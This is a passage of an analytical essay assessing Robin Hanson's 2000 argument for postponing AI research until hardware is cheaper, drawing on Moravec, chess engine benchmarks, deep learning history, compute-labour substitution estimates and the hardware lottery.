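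The LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* challenges the model by testing it against actual training runs. A defender of the model replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly. On that account, the calculation gives a maximum length for training runs but does not explain why a given run ended when it did.

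### From a calculation to research

A training run is still a calculation, but research involves much more. Final training runs account for a minority even of the compute spending on research and development, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The result carries over to a whole research programme only if the task is fixed in advance, nothing researchers learn along the way can change it, and the machines improve whether or not anyone works.

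The first condition holds for the scientist in the 1999 paper, who has a program and knows how many months it will run. A funder of AI research in 2000 had no such program, and so had no N to put into the formula. Writing the program also takes time, and faster machines do little to shorten it. Suppose the 41.2-month calculation needs a year of programming first. If the scientist writes the program during her year of waiting, she still saves 3.25 months. If she takes the year off, writes the program in the second year and then buys her machine, she finishes after about 40 months, more than two months later than if she had started programming right away. If she buys a machine today and spends a year programming before she runs the calculation, she loses a year of hardware progress. The formula only covers when to buy the computer, whereas Hanson proposed postponing the research as well.

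The second condition fails whenever one experiment helps researchers choose the next. Suppose a laboratory wants to test 100 designs, each of which takes a month on today's machine. By the formula, it should wait 35 months and finish after 61. But if the first ten tests would show that 60 of the remaining designs cannot work, a laboratory that starts today needs only 40 months. One that follows the formula will also learn to skip those 60 designs, but only after waiting 35 months, which is too long for a job of 40 tests. It then runs them in just over 10 months on the faster machine and finishes after 45. Early results can also show that a job is larger than expected, in which case the laboratory should have waited longer. Either way, it has to do some of the research to find out how long to wait.

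The third condition was a reasonable assumption about hardware in 2000 but is less secure now. The chips in Epoch AI's figures are accelerators made for AI, and buyers spent about $60 billion on them in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. If AI developers had stopped buying these chips, chip makers would have had less money and less reason to improve them.

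For algorithmic progress the condition plainly fails, because the progress is itself a product of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

speed of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, since researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and β is positive, since ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1.07 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The numbers are uncertain, but if R is zero, algorithmic efficiency does not grow, whatever the other values are.

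The "algorithmic" gains are less automatic than the term suggests. Anson Ho suspects that most of them come from better training data, on which developers spend billions of dollars, and others appear only when somebody trains at a larger scale. A general postponement would stop all of this work.

A single funder can still benefit from waiting if others continue their research, though perhaps not from all of their discoveries. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that algorithmic improvements shared among developers raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period they studied, while efficiency differed between developers by as much as a factor of 61. Some of what the leading companies know therefore reaches outsiders late or not at all, so an outsider who waits should assume a lower rate of improvement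 than the companies' own.

Suppose a job would take 24 months if it started today, and each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 and shared algorithms by a factor of 3. One developer who waits while the rest of the field keeps working should wait about 9 months and will finish 17 months from today. If every developer stops to wait, only the hardware improves. The critical run time, above which waiting leads to an earlier finish, then rises from 8 months to 30, so they should all start immediately. If they wait the 9 months anyway, they will finish nearly 27 months from today.

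Hanson suggested that most of the research should stop, so his argument has to rely mainly on hardware gains. At current rates, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much compute after ten years. If the field kept working and could improve its algorithms by a factor of 3 a year over the same period, the two gains together would multiply effective compute per dollar by about three million. Hardware gains alone might still justify delaying a very large computation, but the funder could not count the algorithmic gains as a benefit of waiting.

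## Whether AI research was limited by hardware

Hanson's premise that AI research is mostly "hardware limited" could mean that known methods would work well on bigger machines, or that bigger machines would help researchers discover new methods sooner. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) describes both effects. Faster processors let researchers train larger neural networks on more data in a reasonable time, so a given algorithm performs better. They also let researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

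A funder who postpones the research needs the effect on discovery, because a pause also delays the invention of new methods.

### Moravec's case for hardware

Moravec gave the fullest argument that hardware limits the pace of AI progress, in his 1998 essay on when computers will match the brain. He started from robot vision, his own field. Thirty years of work had shown that 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) is enough to follow a white line in live video, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, as a cruise missile does, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

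To get from there to a whole brain he used the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. As a check, he calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

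In a comment that the journal printed with the essay, Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times more. But if computers double in speed every year, as Moravec believed they did by the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

Moravec predicted that a machine with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. He was about right on speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, or less than $1,000 in 1997 money, performs about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. He also observed that computer memory had always grown in step with speed, but the card has about 24,000 megabytes, far short of the 100 million he estimated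 for the brain.

Moravec's explanation for the slow progress of AI matters more for Hanson's premise. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew by a factor of 100,000, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he considered barely enough for an insect. In the 1960s, a few laboratories had machines that cost millions of dollars. As the number of research groups grew and funding shrank, laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones, and by 1990 they could get 1 MIPS for $1,000. Moravec mainly blamed a lack of money, but also habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been good enough.

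After 1990 machines stopped getting cheaper, but their power doubled every year. It reached 500 MIPS by 1998 and, according to Moravec's caption to a later chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Results improved at the same time. At 10 MIPS, programs read printed text with hand-built feature detectors, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In *Robots*, a talk from the same month as Hanson's message, Moravec (2000) gives a similar series for mobile robots. In 1980 the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres on 1 MIPS. By 1990, 10 MIPS let a robot map its surroundings in two dimensions as it moved, and by 2000, 1,000 MIPS was enough for dense three-dimensional maps.

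Chess was the main exception to the freeze. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and engineers built special chess chips. Between 1956 and 1997, programs went from a beginner's rating to the world champion's, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-millionfold. Chess is the closest thing to a control group in Moravec's argument, because it had more hardware than the rest of AI in the same decades and made steadier progress. But chess also suits fast machines unusually well, since a program that looks further ahead almost always plays better.

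### Hanson's objections in 1998

Hanson was sceptical when he commented on Moravec's essay, two and a half years before he posted his own proposal. He asked whose computer was supposed to limit progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If it was the fastest machine that anybody in AI could use, Moravec needed to show that its power had not grown either. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

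Moravec replied that he had tried a parallel computer in 1992. Its processors communicated so slowly that his robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer already reached 20. He also calculated that giving 1% of AI laboratories all the field's equipment would have gained them about seven years, but he expected the field to lose 90% of its funding in the political fallout.

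Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields seemed to depend on processor speed. They had instead picked problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge someone would have to enter. Moravec's evidence therefore came from the fields most likely to support him. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and a vast store of knowledge. Hanson pointed out that knowledge might not accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, but he still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

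Moravec then sketched a model in which AI needs 100 million MIPS, a 100-MIPS workstation costs $100,000 a year, a researcher costs the same, and computing halves in price every year. If a thousand researchers have one workstation each, they get sufficient hardware in year 20. If the field fires seven eighths of them and spends the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers left, each with a $10 million machine, it is ready in year 14. Because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then.

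Hanson wanted a production function, which is economists' term for a formula that calculates output from inputs. It would give the rate of successful trials from the speed of the machines and the number of researchers, and the best research plan could be derived from it. He added that if researchers did not become less productive as their number grew, the best plan would be to stop research at once and "hire millions of researchers the day the hardware is cheap enough." His message of October 2000 makes the argument for waiting without this condition.

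### The case for software

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked forecasts like Moravec's in *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in September 2000, a month before Hanson's message. He thought software techniques had not kept up with hardware. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files, and his much faster new one needed all night. One reason was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Another was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements."

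The indexing program is a poor guide to AI, though. Lanier admitted that speech recognition and language translation had improved, and these were two of the AI problems for which researchers had just gotten faster machines.

Mike Linksvayer put the objection to Leitl more sharply in April 2002. In a message that Leitl quotes, he asked what people could do to advance AI with hardware a thousand times faster that they could not do already. Computers were by then a thousand times faster than during the AI boom of the mid-1980s, and he saw software as by far the bigger challenge. Leitl repeated his view from 2000 that hardware and software both held AI back. He wrote that the first use of a very large machine is to find out how to use it. He added that clever approaches depend on a limited supply of people, and that more computing power lets those people use stupid, brute-force approaches instead.

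Linksvayer (2002) replied that even a brute-force approach needs a good design to produce anything useful. He agreed that hardware would improve on a fairly predictable schedule, but thought the path to adequate software was far less clear. He also asked how much of the world's growing computing power people were using to work on problems that led towards AI. Moravec would have said almost none for the years before 1990.

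Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue that includes an imaginary Moravec. Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the supply of computing power, knowledge of algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first, he says, and not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. Moravec had projected in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010. Yudkowsky notes that this happened in 2008, and no human-level AI followed.

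This is a good objection to using Moravec's estimate to predict when AI will arrive. It is a weaker objection to the view that faster hardware speeds up research, because that view doesn't depend on knowing how much compute is enough. Yudkowsky's account is even compatible with that view, since one way to learn about algorithms is to run them.

Shulman and Sandberg noted in their 2010 talk that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but that machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that hardware helps in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that in many fields the link is weak and better software often brings bigger jumps. He suspected that AI depends on rare inventions that must come one after another.

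The billionfold figure overstates how much extra computing power AI had been tested with. If Moravec was right that AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS, they got almost none of the growth of the first twenty years. Sandberg also wrote two years before neural networks began to win image recognition competitions.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the improvement on particular problems came from hardware and how much from software. Software's share was largest for the production-planning problem in LessWrong's example of an overhang, where hardware improved performance by a factor of 1.6 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2. But this is only one benchmark, and production planning is not an AI problem in the usual sense.

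According to Brundage's summary, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware did, or between a third and a half of the total.

Chess allows a more direct test, because old programs still run and a player's strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor Hippke had Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, the speed of a desktop processor from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chips to reach that level in 1997.

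In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke reran the analysis using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of converting from MIPS. The corrected result was that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. The programs that people actually ran on home computers reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

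The rerun also shows that the value of more hardware depends on how much a program already has. Stockfish 8 scored 3,302 when it could examine 17.5 million positions per move. Cutting that number by a factor of 16 lowered its score by only 97 points, while a sixteenfold cut from 68,000 positions to about 4,000 lowered it by 899. A chess programmer would therefore have had good reason to call the problem hardware-limited in the 1980s, but would have good reason to reject that description today, even with the same software.

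Hippke then tried the reverse, running old software on new hardware. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, so he could not measure the gap in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over the same eight years, a good processor for under $1,000 had become about eight times as fast, which gave the old version another 189 Elo points. That was 30 or 50% of the gap between the versions, depending on which of two rating methods he used, and he credited software with the other 50 to 70%. Counting doublings gives a similar split, with five for software and three for hardware. All the games were fast (30 seconds or less), so the split might differ in tournament play.

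None of these measurements fully separates the effects of hardware and software, because faster hardware also helped developers improve the software. Hippke explains in a comment on the rerun that Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. The processor Hippke used for 2021 examines about 560 times as many positions per second as a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999, so a batch of test games that takes an hour on the newer chip would have taken more than three weeks on the older one. Developers in 1999 could still have had the same ideas, but they would have had to choose among them mostly by judgement.

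### Deep learning

The clearest evidence since then comes from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Its developers had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures in five to six days, using two graphics cards that could together perform about 3 trillion operations per second.

This allows a rough answer to Linksvayer's question. A 1,000-MIPS computer, the kind AI researchers had in 2000, would have needed more than 40 years for the same training run, or about 15 if the cards worked at only a third of their top speed. A machine a thousand times faster would have finished in less than three weeks. The comparison is crude because it treats one instruction as equal to one arithmetic operation. It also assumes that somebody had the network design and the pictures. But even a researcher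 who had both could not have used an ordinary computer of 2000 to find out that the method worked.

Fast enough computers did exist. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, about the same as AlexNet's two graphics cards. Those machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners used them for physics. So in 2000 the obstacle was the price of compute, which researchers could have overcome either by waiting or with a much larger budget.

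Deep learning also weakened Hanson's second objection to Moravec. Language and common sense had seemed to depend on knowledge that people would have to enter by hand, but language models acquire much of it by training on huge collections of text, which takes compute. Moravec had seen the beginning of this in 1998, when he remarked that learning programs were better at adjusting many parameters than "the overburdened programmers."

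More compute still improves known methods, as the Llama models in Ho and colleagues' study show. But researchers had to write new software before they could use that much hardware. Brundage gives the example of DistBelief, a 2012 system that trained a single network across a large cluster of computers.

Developers got most of their additional compute by spending more, not by waiting for cheaper chips. *From AGI to ASI* estimates tenfold yearly growth in compute, counting gains from better algorithms. If algorithms account for a factor of 3 and cheaper chips for 1.5, higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2. In 1998, Moravec assumed that more money buys "merely linear increases" in computing power, while waiting brings exponential ones. But AI companies' budgets have also grown exponentially for more than a decade, and faster than chips have become cheaper.

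### Whether researchers can substitute for compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated something close to the production function that Hanson had asked Moravec for. Their model turns research compute and researchers' labour into better algorithms, and they wanted to know how easily one input replaces the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, written σ:

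% change in compute per researcher ≈ σ × % change in (wage ÷ price of compute)

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories increase compute per researcher by more than 1%. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a laboratory that is short of one gains little from more of the other. If σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in a fixed proportion.

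Hanson's premise fits a case where σ is low and compute is scarce, because adding researchers then does little. If σ is high, a laboratory with slow machines can compensate with more careful thought, so hardware slows research but never stops it.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, training compute and the rental price of processors for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, the research input is the amount of compute, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. In their alternative model, the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so a laboratory whose models grow tenfold needs ten times the compute to run the same number of experiments. Here σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but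 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes the inputs almost perfect complements.

The two results differ because the economic models assign opposite price trends to the same purchases. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But the largest AI models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Laboratories that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose relative price is rising presumably can't replace it with researchers.

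| Test | σ, compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is fair for large experiments, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, just within the range for complements.

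The alternative model has a worse problem with its data. No laboratory published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory can run, however much their price changes, which pushes σ towards zero. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI states that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending.

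On the other hand, if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed its result, but the result changed completely. So neither figure is reliable. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a result from a model a thousandth of the full size also holds at full size, researchers need far less compute to make discoveries. Whitfill and Wu assume that small experiments stay equally reliable over time.

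Work from 2026 has not settled whether hardware limits AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model but mentions that it could strongly complement researchers' labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments. They would be unlikely to do so if thinking could easily replace experiments, but this doesn't show how much faster they would make discoveries with twice the compute.

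The claim about performance is therefore well supported for the whole period since 1960, at least on problems where programs could use the extra speed. Software also contributed, accounting for between a third and 70% of the improvement in Grace's and Hippke's measurements.

It is harder to say when the claim about discovery was true. Between 1960 and 1990, most AI programs had so little computing power that their failures are almost no evidence of what faster machines would have revealed. Around 2000, when Hanson made his proposal, an affordable computer could not have run the kind of experiment that convinced the field in 2012, so he was probably right about neural networks. Since 2012, experiments have clearly needed a great deal of compute, but AI laboratories have also competed hard for researchers. Nobody has yet shown that more compute would speed up discovery much more than additional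 researchers would, which Hanson's premise requires.

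## How much early research is worth once hardware arrives

The argument for waiting also depends on later research needing little from early research, or on later researchers being able to redo the early work easily. A funder who skips early research loses nothing if its results become useless once computers are fast, and loses some time if they stay useful but are easy to rediscover.

### Knowledge that researchers built in by hand

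In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that much early AI research became useless. Most researchers, he writes, work as if the compute available to them were constant, because hardware changes little during a typical project. To get results in that time, they write their own knowledge of a subject into the program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more compute eventually overtakes the program.

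Sutton finds the pattern in four fields. Most chess researchers tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Deep learning has since relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that searched for edges and other features, but modern neural networks don't use those methods. Sutton calls the effort to copy how researchers believed their own minds worked "a colossal waste."

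Sutton's advice is about what to research, while Hanson's similar-sounding advice is about when to do it. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as compute grows, but people had to do research on those methods too. A funder in 1970 who took his advice would have moved money from hand-built knowledge to general methods. His advice supports postponing AI research as a whole only if the work on general methods could also have waited.

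The two kinds of work are also easier to tell apart in hindsight. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. These are human assumptions about images, such as that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. Stockfish 8, the 2016 chess program that reached Kasparov's level on 1990s hardware, still judged positions by rules that people had written.

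### How fast a neglected field catches up

Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) reports a more direct defence of the second premise. Kaufman was assessing the risk from superintelligent AI and interviewed an unnamed researcher at one of the main industrial laboratories. The researcher thought that hardware and data were almost the only limits on progress, and that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly the AI of 2017 within ten to twenty years. The researcher also thought that neglecting an area does little lasting harm, because a few years of faster hardware make many discoveries in it easy and the area quickly catches up.

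Taken literally, the estimate of ten to twenty years means that a field that did nothing until 2017 and then started work on modern machines would reach the level of 2017 between 2027 and 2037. A funder who waited would save most of the cost of sixty years of research but get the results ten to twenty years late. The estimate for a neglected area is only a "few years", presumably because the area can borrow methods from the rest of the field, which has kept working. Hanson wanted most of the research to stop, so the longer estimate fits his proposal better.

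The estimate is one person's guess. Kaufman cautioned that neglected work catches up only if researchers tend to pursue most of the best directions open to them. If they usually overlook many good ones, faster hardware doesn't guarantee that anyone will return to a particular idea.

### Three methods that came early

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and long short-term memory all existed years or decades before they became dominant. Their histories show what was missing in the meantime and suggest how hard each method would have been to find later.

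**Backpropagation** is the calculation behind nearly all training of neural networks. It works out whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in a network would reduce the error. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule from calculus, so one pass covers all the numbers. Testing each number separately would take a million runs for a network with a million numbers.

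Engineers and mathematicians worked on calculations related to backpropagation in the early 1960s. According to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the first explicit and efficient version for networks of any shape was apparently in a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, who did not mention neural networks. In 1974 Paul Werbos suggested using the method to train neural networks, but he did not publish the work until 1981. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), a thesis, attributes the delay to the AI winter, when interest and funding had collapsed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation by showing that a network's inner layers learned useful features on their own. Machine learning researchers later lost interest again, as Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied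 to computational mechanics* (2022). The method became dominant with the deep networks developed after 2012.

In between, it mostly lacked compute and data. Hinton confirmed in the same interview that many people had invented backpropagation independently before 1986, which suggests that a later generation would have found it quickly. But sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the experiments that made the method popular. Finding the formula was easier than showing why it mattered, which required someone to train a network and look at what it had learned. The computers of 1986 were fast enough for this.

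Convolutional networks look for the same small pattern, such as an edge, everywhere in an image, so they don't have to learn a separate detector for every position. Finn and Anari (2020), in *Lecture 18*, date the first one, Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, to 1980, and the first one trained with backpropagation, by Yann LeCun and colleagues, to 1989. According to Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, LeCun's network, which read handwritten zip codes, had about 1,000 neurons and a dataset of 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Karpathy finds that apart from these numbers the 1989 paper "reads remarkably modern." Convolutional networks came into wide use 23 years later, with AlexNet.

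AlexNet's developers had about 165 times as many training images as LeCun's group, and the images were far more detailed. They came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li began in 2006, according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*. Researchers in 1989 also lacked later training techniques. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and applied modern techniques to it. According to *深度神经网络*, a Chinese and English summary of his post, the techniques cut the error rate by 60%, and training ran about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. Some of these techniques could therefore have helped even on a tiny problem, but developing them on the machines of the time would have taken great patience.

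Later researchers would probably have found convolution without much trouble. Reusing one detector across the whole image saves compute, so anyone who trained networks on images had a reason to try it. They could also have modeled it on the visual cortex. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) traces the design to cells that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in 1962.

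**Long short-term memory (LSTM)** is a network that reads sequences such as speech or text one item at a time and learns what to keep in memory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and by the mid-2010s large companies used it for speech recognition and translation. Until then, it too had lacked the necessary compute and large collections of recordings and text.

The LSTM is harder to invent than the other two. Its memory cells fix a specific fault of earlier sequence networks, in which the training signal faded as it passed back through a long sequence. People had to train such networks and find out why they failed before they could look for a fix. But the LSTM led the field only briefly, because in 2017 researchers began to replace it with the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which processes all the items in a sequence at once during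 training.

It is doubtful that the Transformer could have come without the LSTM, so skipping the LSTM might have set back later research. The Transformer's main mechanism is attention, which lets the network weigh every item in a sequence against the others. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 to improve translation networks that read one item at a time. They might have thought of it anyway, but a problem with those networks led them to it, and hardly anyone uses such networks for translation now.

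### The serial bottleneck

Hanson had imagined hiring millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. The plan fails if research has a serial bottleneck, a sequence of dependent steps that adding people cannot shorten much. *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's account of his talk with Shulman, suggests that 10,000 researchers with one year probably could not outdo 1,000 researchers with ten, although both groups put in 10,000 person-years. Both groups must wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next, and the larger group has only a tenth of the time.

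A simple formula shows the effect:

time needed = s + p/n

The research takes s + p/n years, where s is the number of years it would take even with unlimited staff, p is the work that can be divided among researchers, in person-years, and n is the number of researchers. If s is 5 years and p is 5,000 person-years, 1,000 researchers need 10 years, 10,000 need 5.5, and a million still need slightly more than 5.

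Sandberg did not measure s, and the comparison is his judgement. Tadepalli's innovation equation leads to the same conclusion because it accounts for duplicated effort, which its exponent λ measures. Ignoring the effect of earlier progress, ten times as many people working for a tenth of the time achieve 10^(λ−1) times as much, or about a third as much if λ were 0.5.

Fast computers do shorten the parts of the chain that consist of computing. Suppose the chain has ten steps, each with two months of thinking and four months of computing, so that it takes five years on present machines. On machines a hundred times as fast, the computing in each step takes little more than a day, and the chain takes about 20 months. Waiting for such machines saves more than three years of research time, but the funder who waits still needs those 20 months once the machines arrive. Kaufman's researcher allowed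 ten to twenty years for repeating the history of AI on good hardware, which is in effect a guess at how long the real chain is.

### An AI that runs a million times too slowly

If the chain is long, researchers have a reason to start early, so that the software is finished when the hardware arrives. Yudkowsky defended an extreme version of this in April 2000, six months before Hanson's message. Linksvayer had asked why an intelligent program on inadequate hardware could not just be very slow. Billy Brown replied that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless.

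Yudkowsky answered that even a slow AI would do "a great deal of good." It could rewrite its own code, though slowly. It would run faster on next year's machines, or its makers could use it to persuade IBM or another funder to buy more machines right away. They would also know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. They could put the program on a CD and give it to Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, to run on the first computer built from molecular parts.

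A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so the program would reach human speed after 40 years if hardware speed doubled every two years, or after 20 years if it doubled every year, as Moravec believed. Its owners would then have a working AI, while a funder who had waited would only be starting to pay for the research.

Yudkowsky's answer is weak on how anyone would know that the program worked. At a millionth of human speed, one second of thought would take nearly 12 days and an hour's conversation would take 114 years, so developers could not test or correct the program in any ordinary way. They might prove something about it mathematically or test small parts, but they could hardly be sure they had built a mind.

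His answer also assumes that people write the intelligence into the program themselves. If the program has to learn it, and training takes four months on adequate hardware, the same training would take more than 300,000 years on a machine a million times slower. The researchers could therefore put only a training method on the CD. In effect, neural network researchers did this in the 1980s. They showed that backpropagation worked on small problems, and their successors ran it on vastly faster machines.

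### The hardware lottery

Slow machines also affect which ideas people think are good. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades.

Her main example is deep neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that a machine can carry out at the same time. For decades researchers mainly had general-purpose processors, which handle complicated instructions well but pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel. This made training a network with many layers impractical. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for them, and the projects were short-lived.

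The solution was the graphics processor, which chip makers had developed to draw video game images quickly. Drawing images also requires many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on these chips. Hooker compares two experiments to show how much this mattered. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

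Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules and are cumbersome for neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the mainstream worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Hooker thinks the approach's long popularity is inseparable from how well it fitted the tools. LeCun (2019) agrees in *Deep Learning Hardware* that hardware and software tools greatly influenced neural network research.

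This matters for Hanson's second premise because it makes early negative results worth less than they seem. When researchers in 1995 found that a method did not work, they had often found only that it did not work on their machines. Such research can waste money and also do harm, because others then avoid the method.

Researchers who start late are still subject to the hardware lottery. They judge ideas by the machines of their own day, which suit whatever has already succeeded. Hooker's example is the capsule network of 2017, a design meant to capture the spatial relations between the parts of an image better than convolutional networks do. It ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very badly on chips optimised for ordinary neural networks. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker admits that such counterfactual questions are hard to answer.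 A funder who waits also needs the right kind of hardware, as the graphics processors of the 2000s show. They ended the wait for neural networks, but they came from a market unrelated to AI.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested how much a method's value depends on the amount of compute. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

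Researchers trained small Transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how each change affected the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

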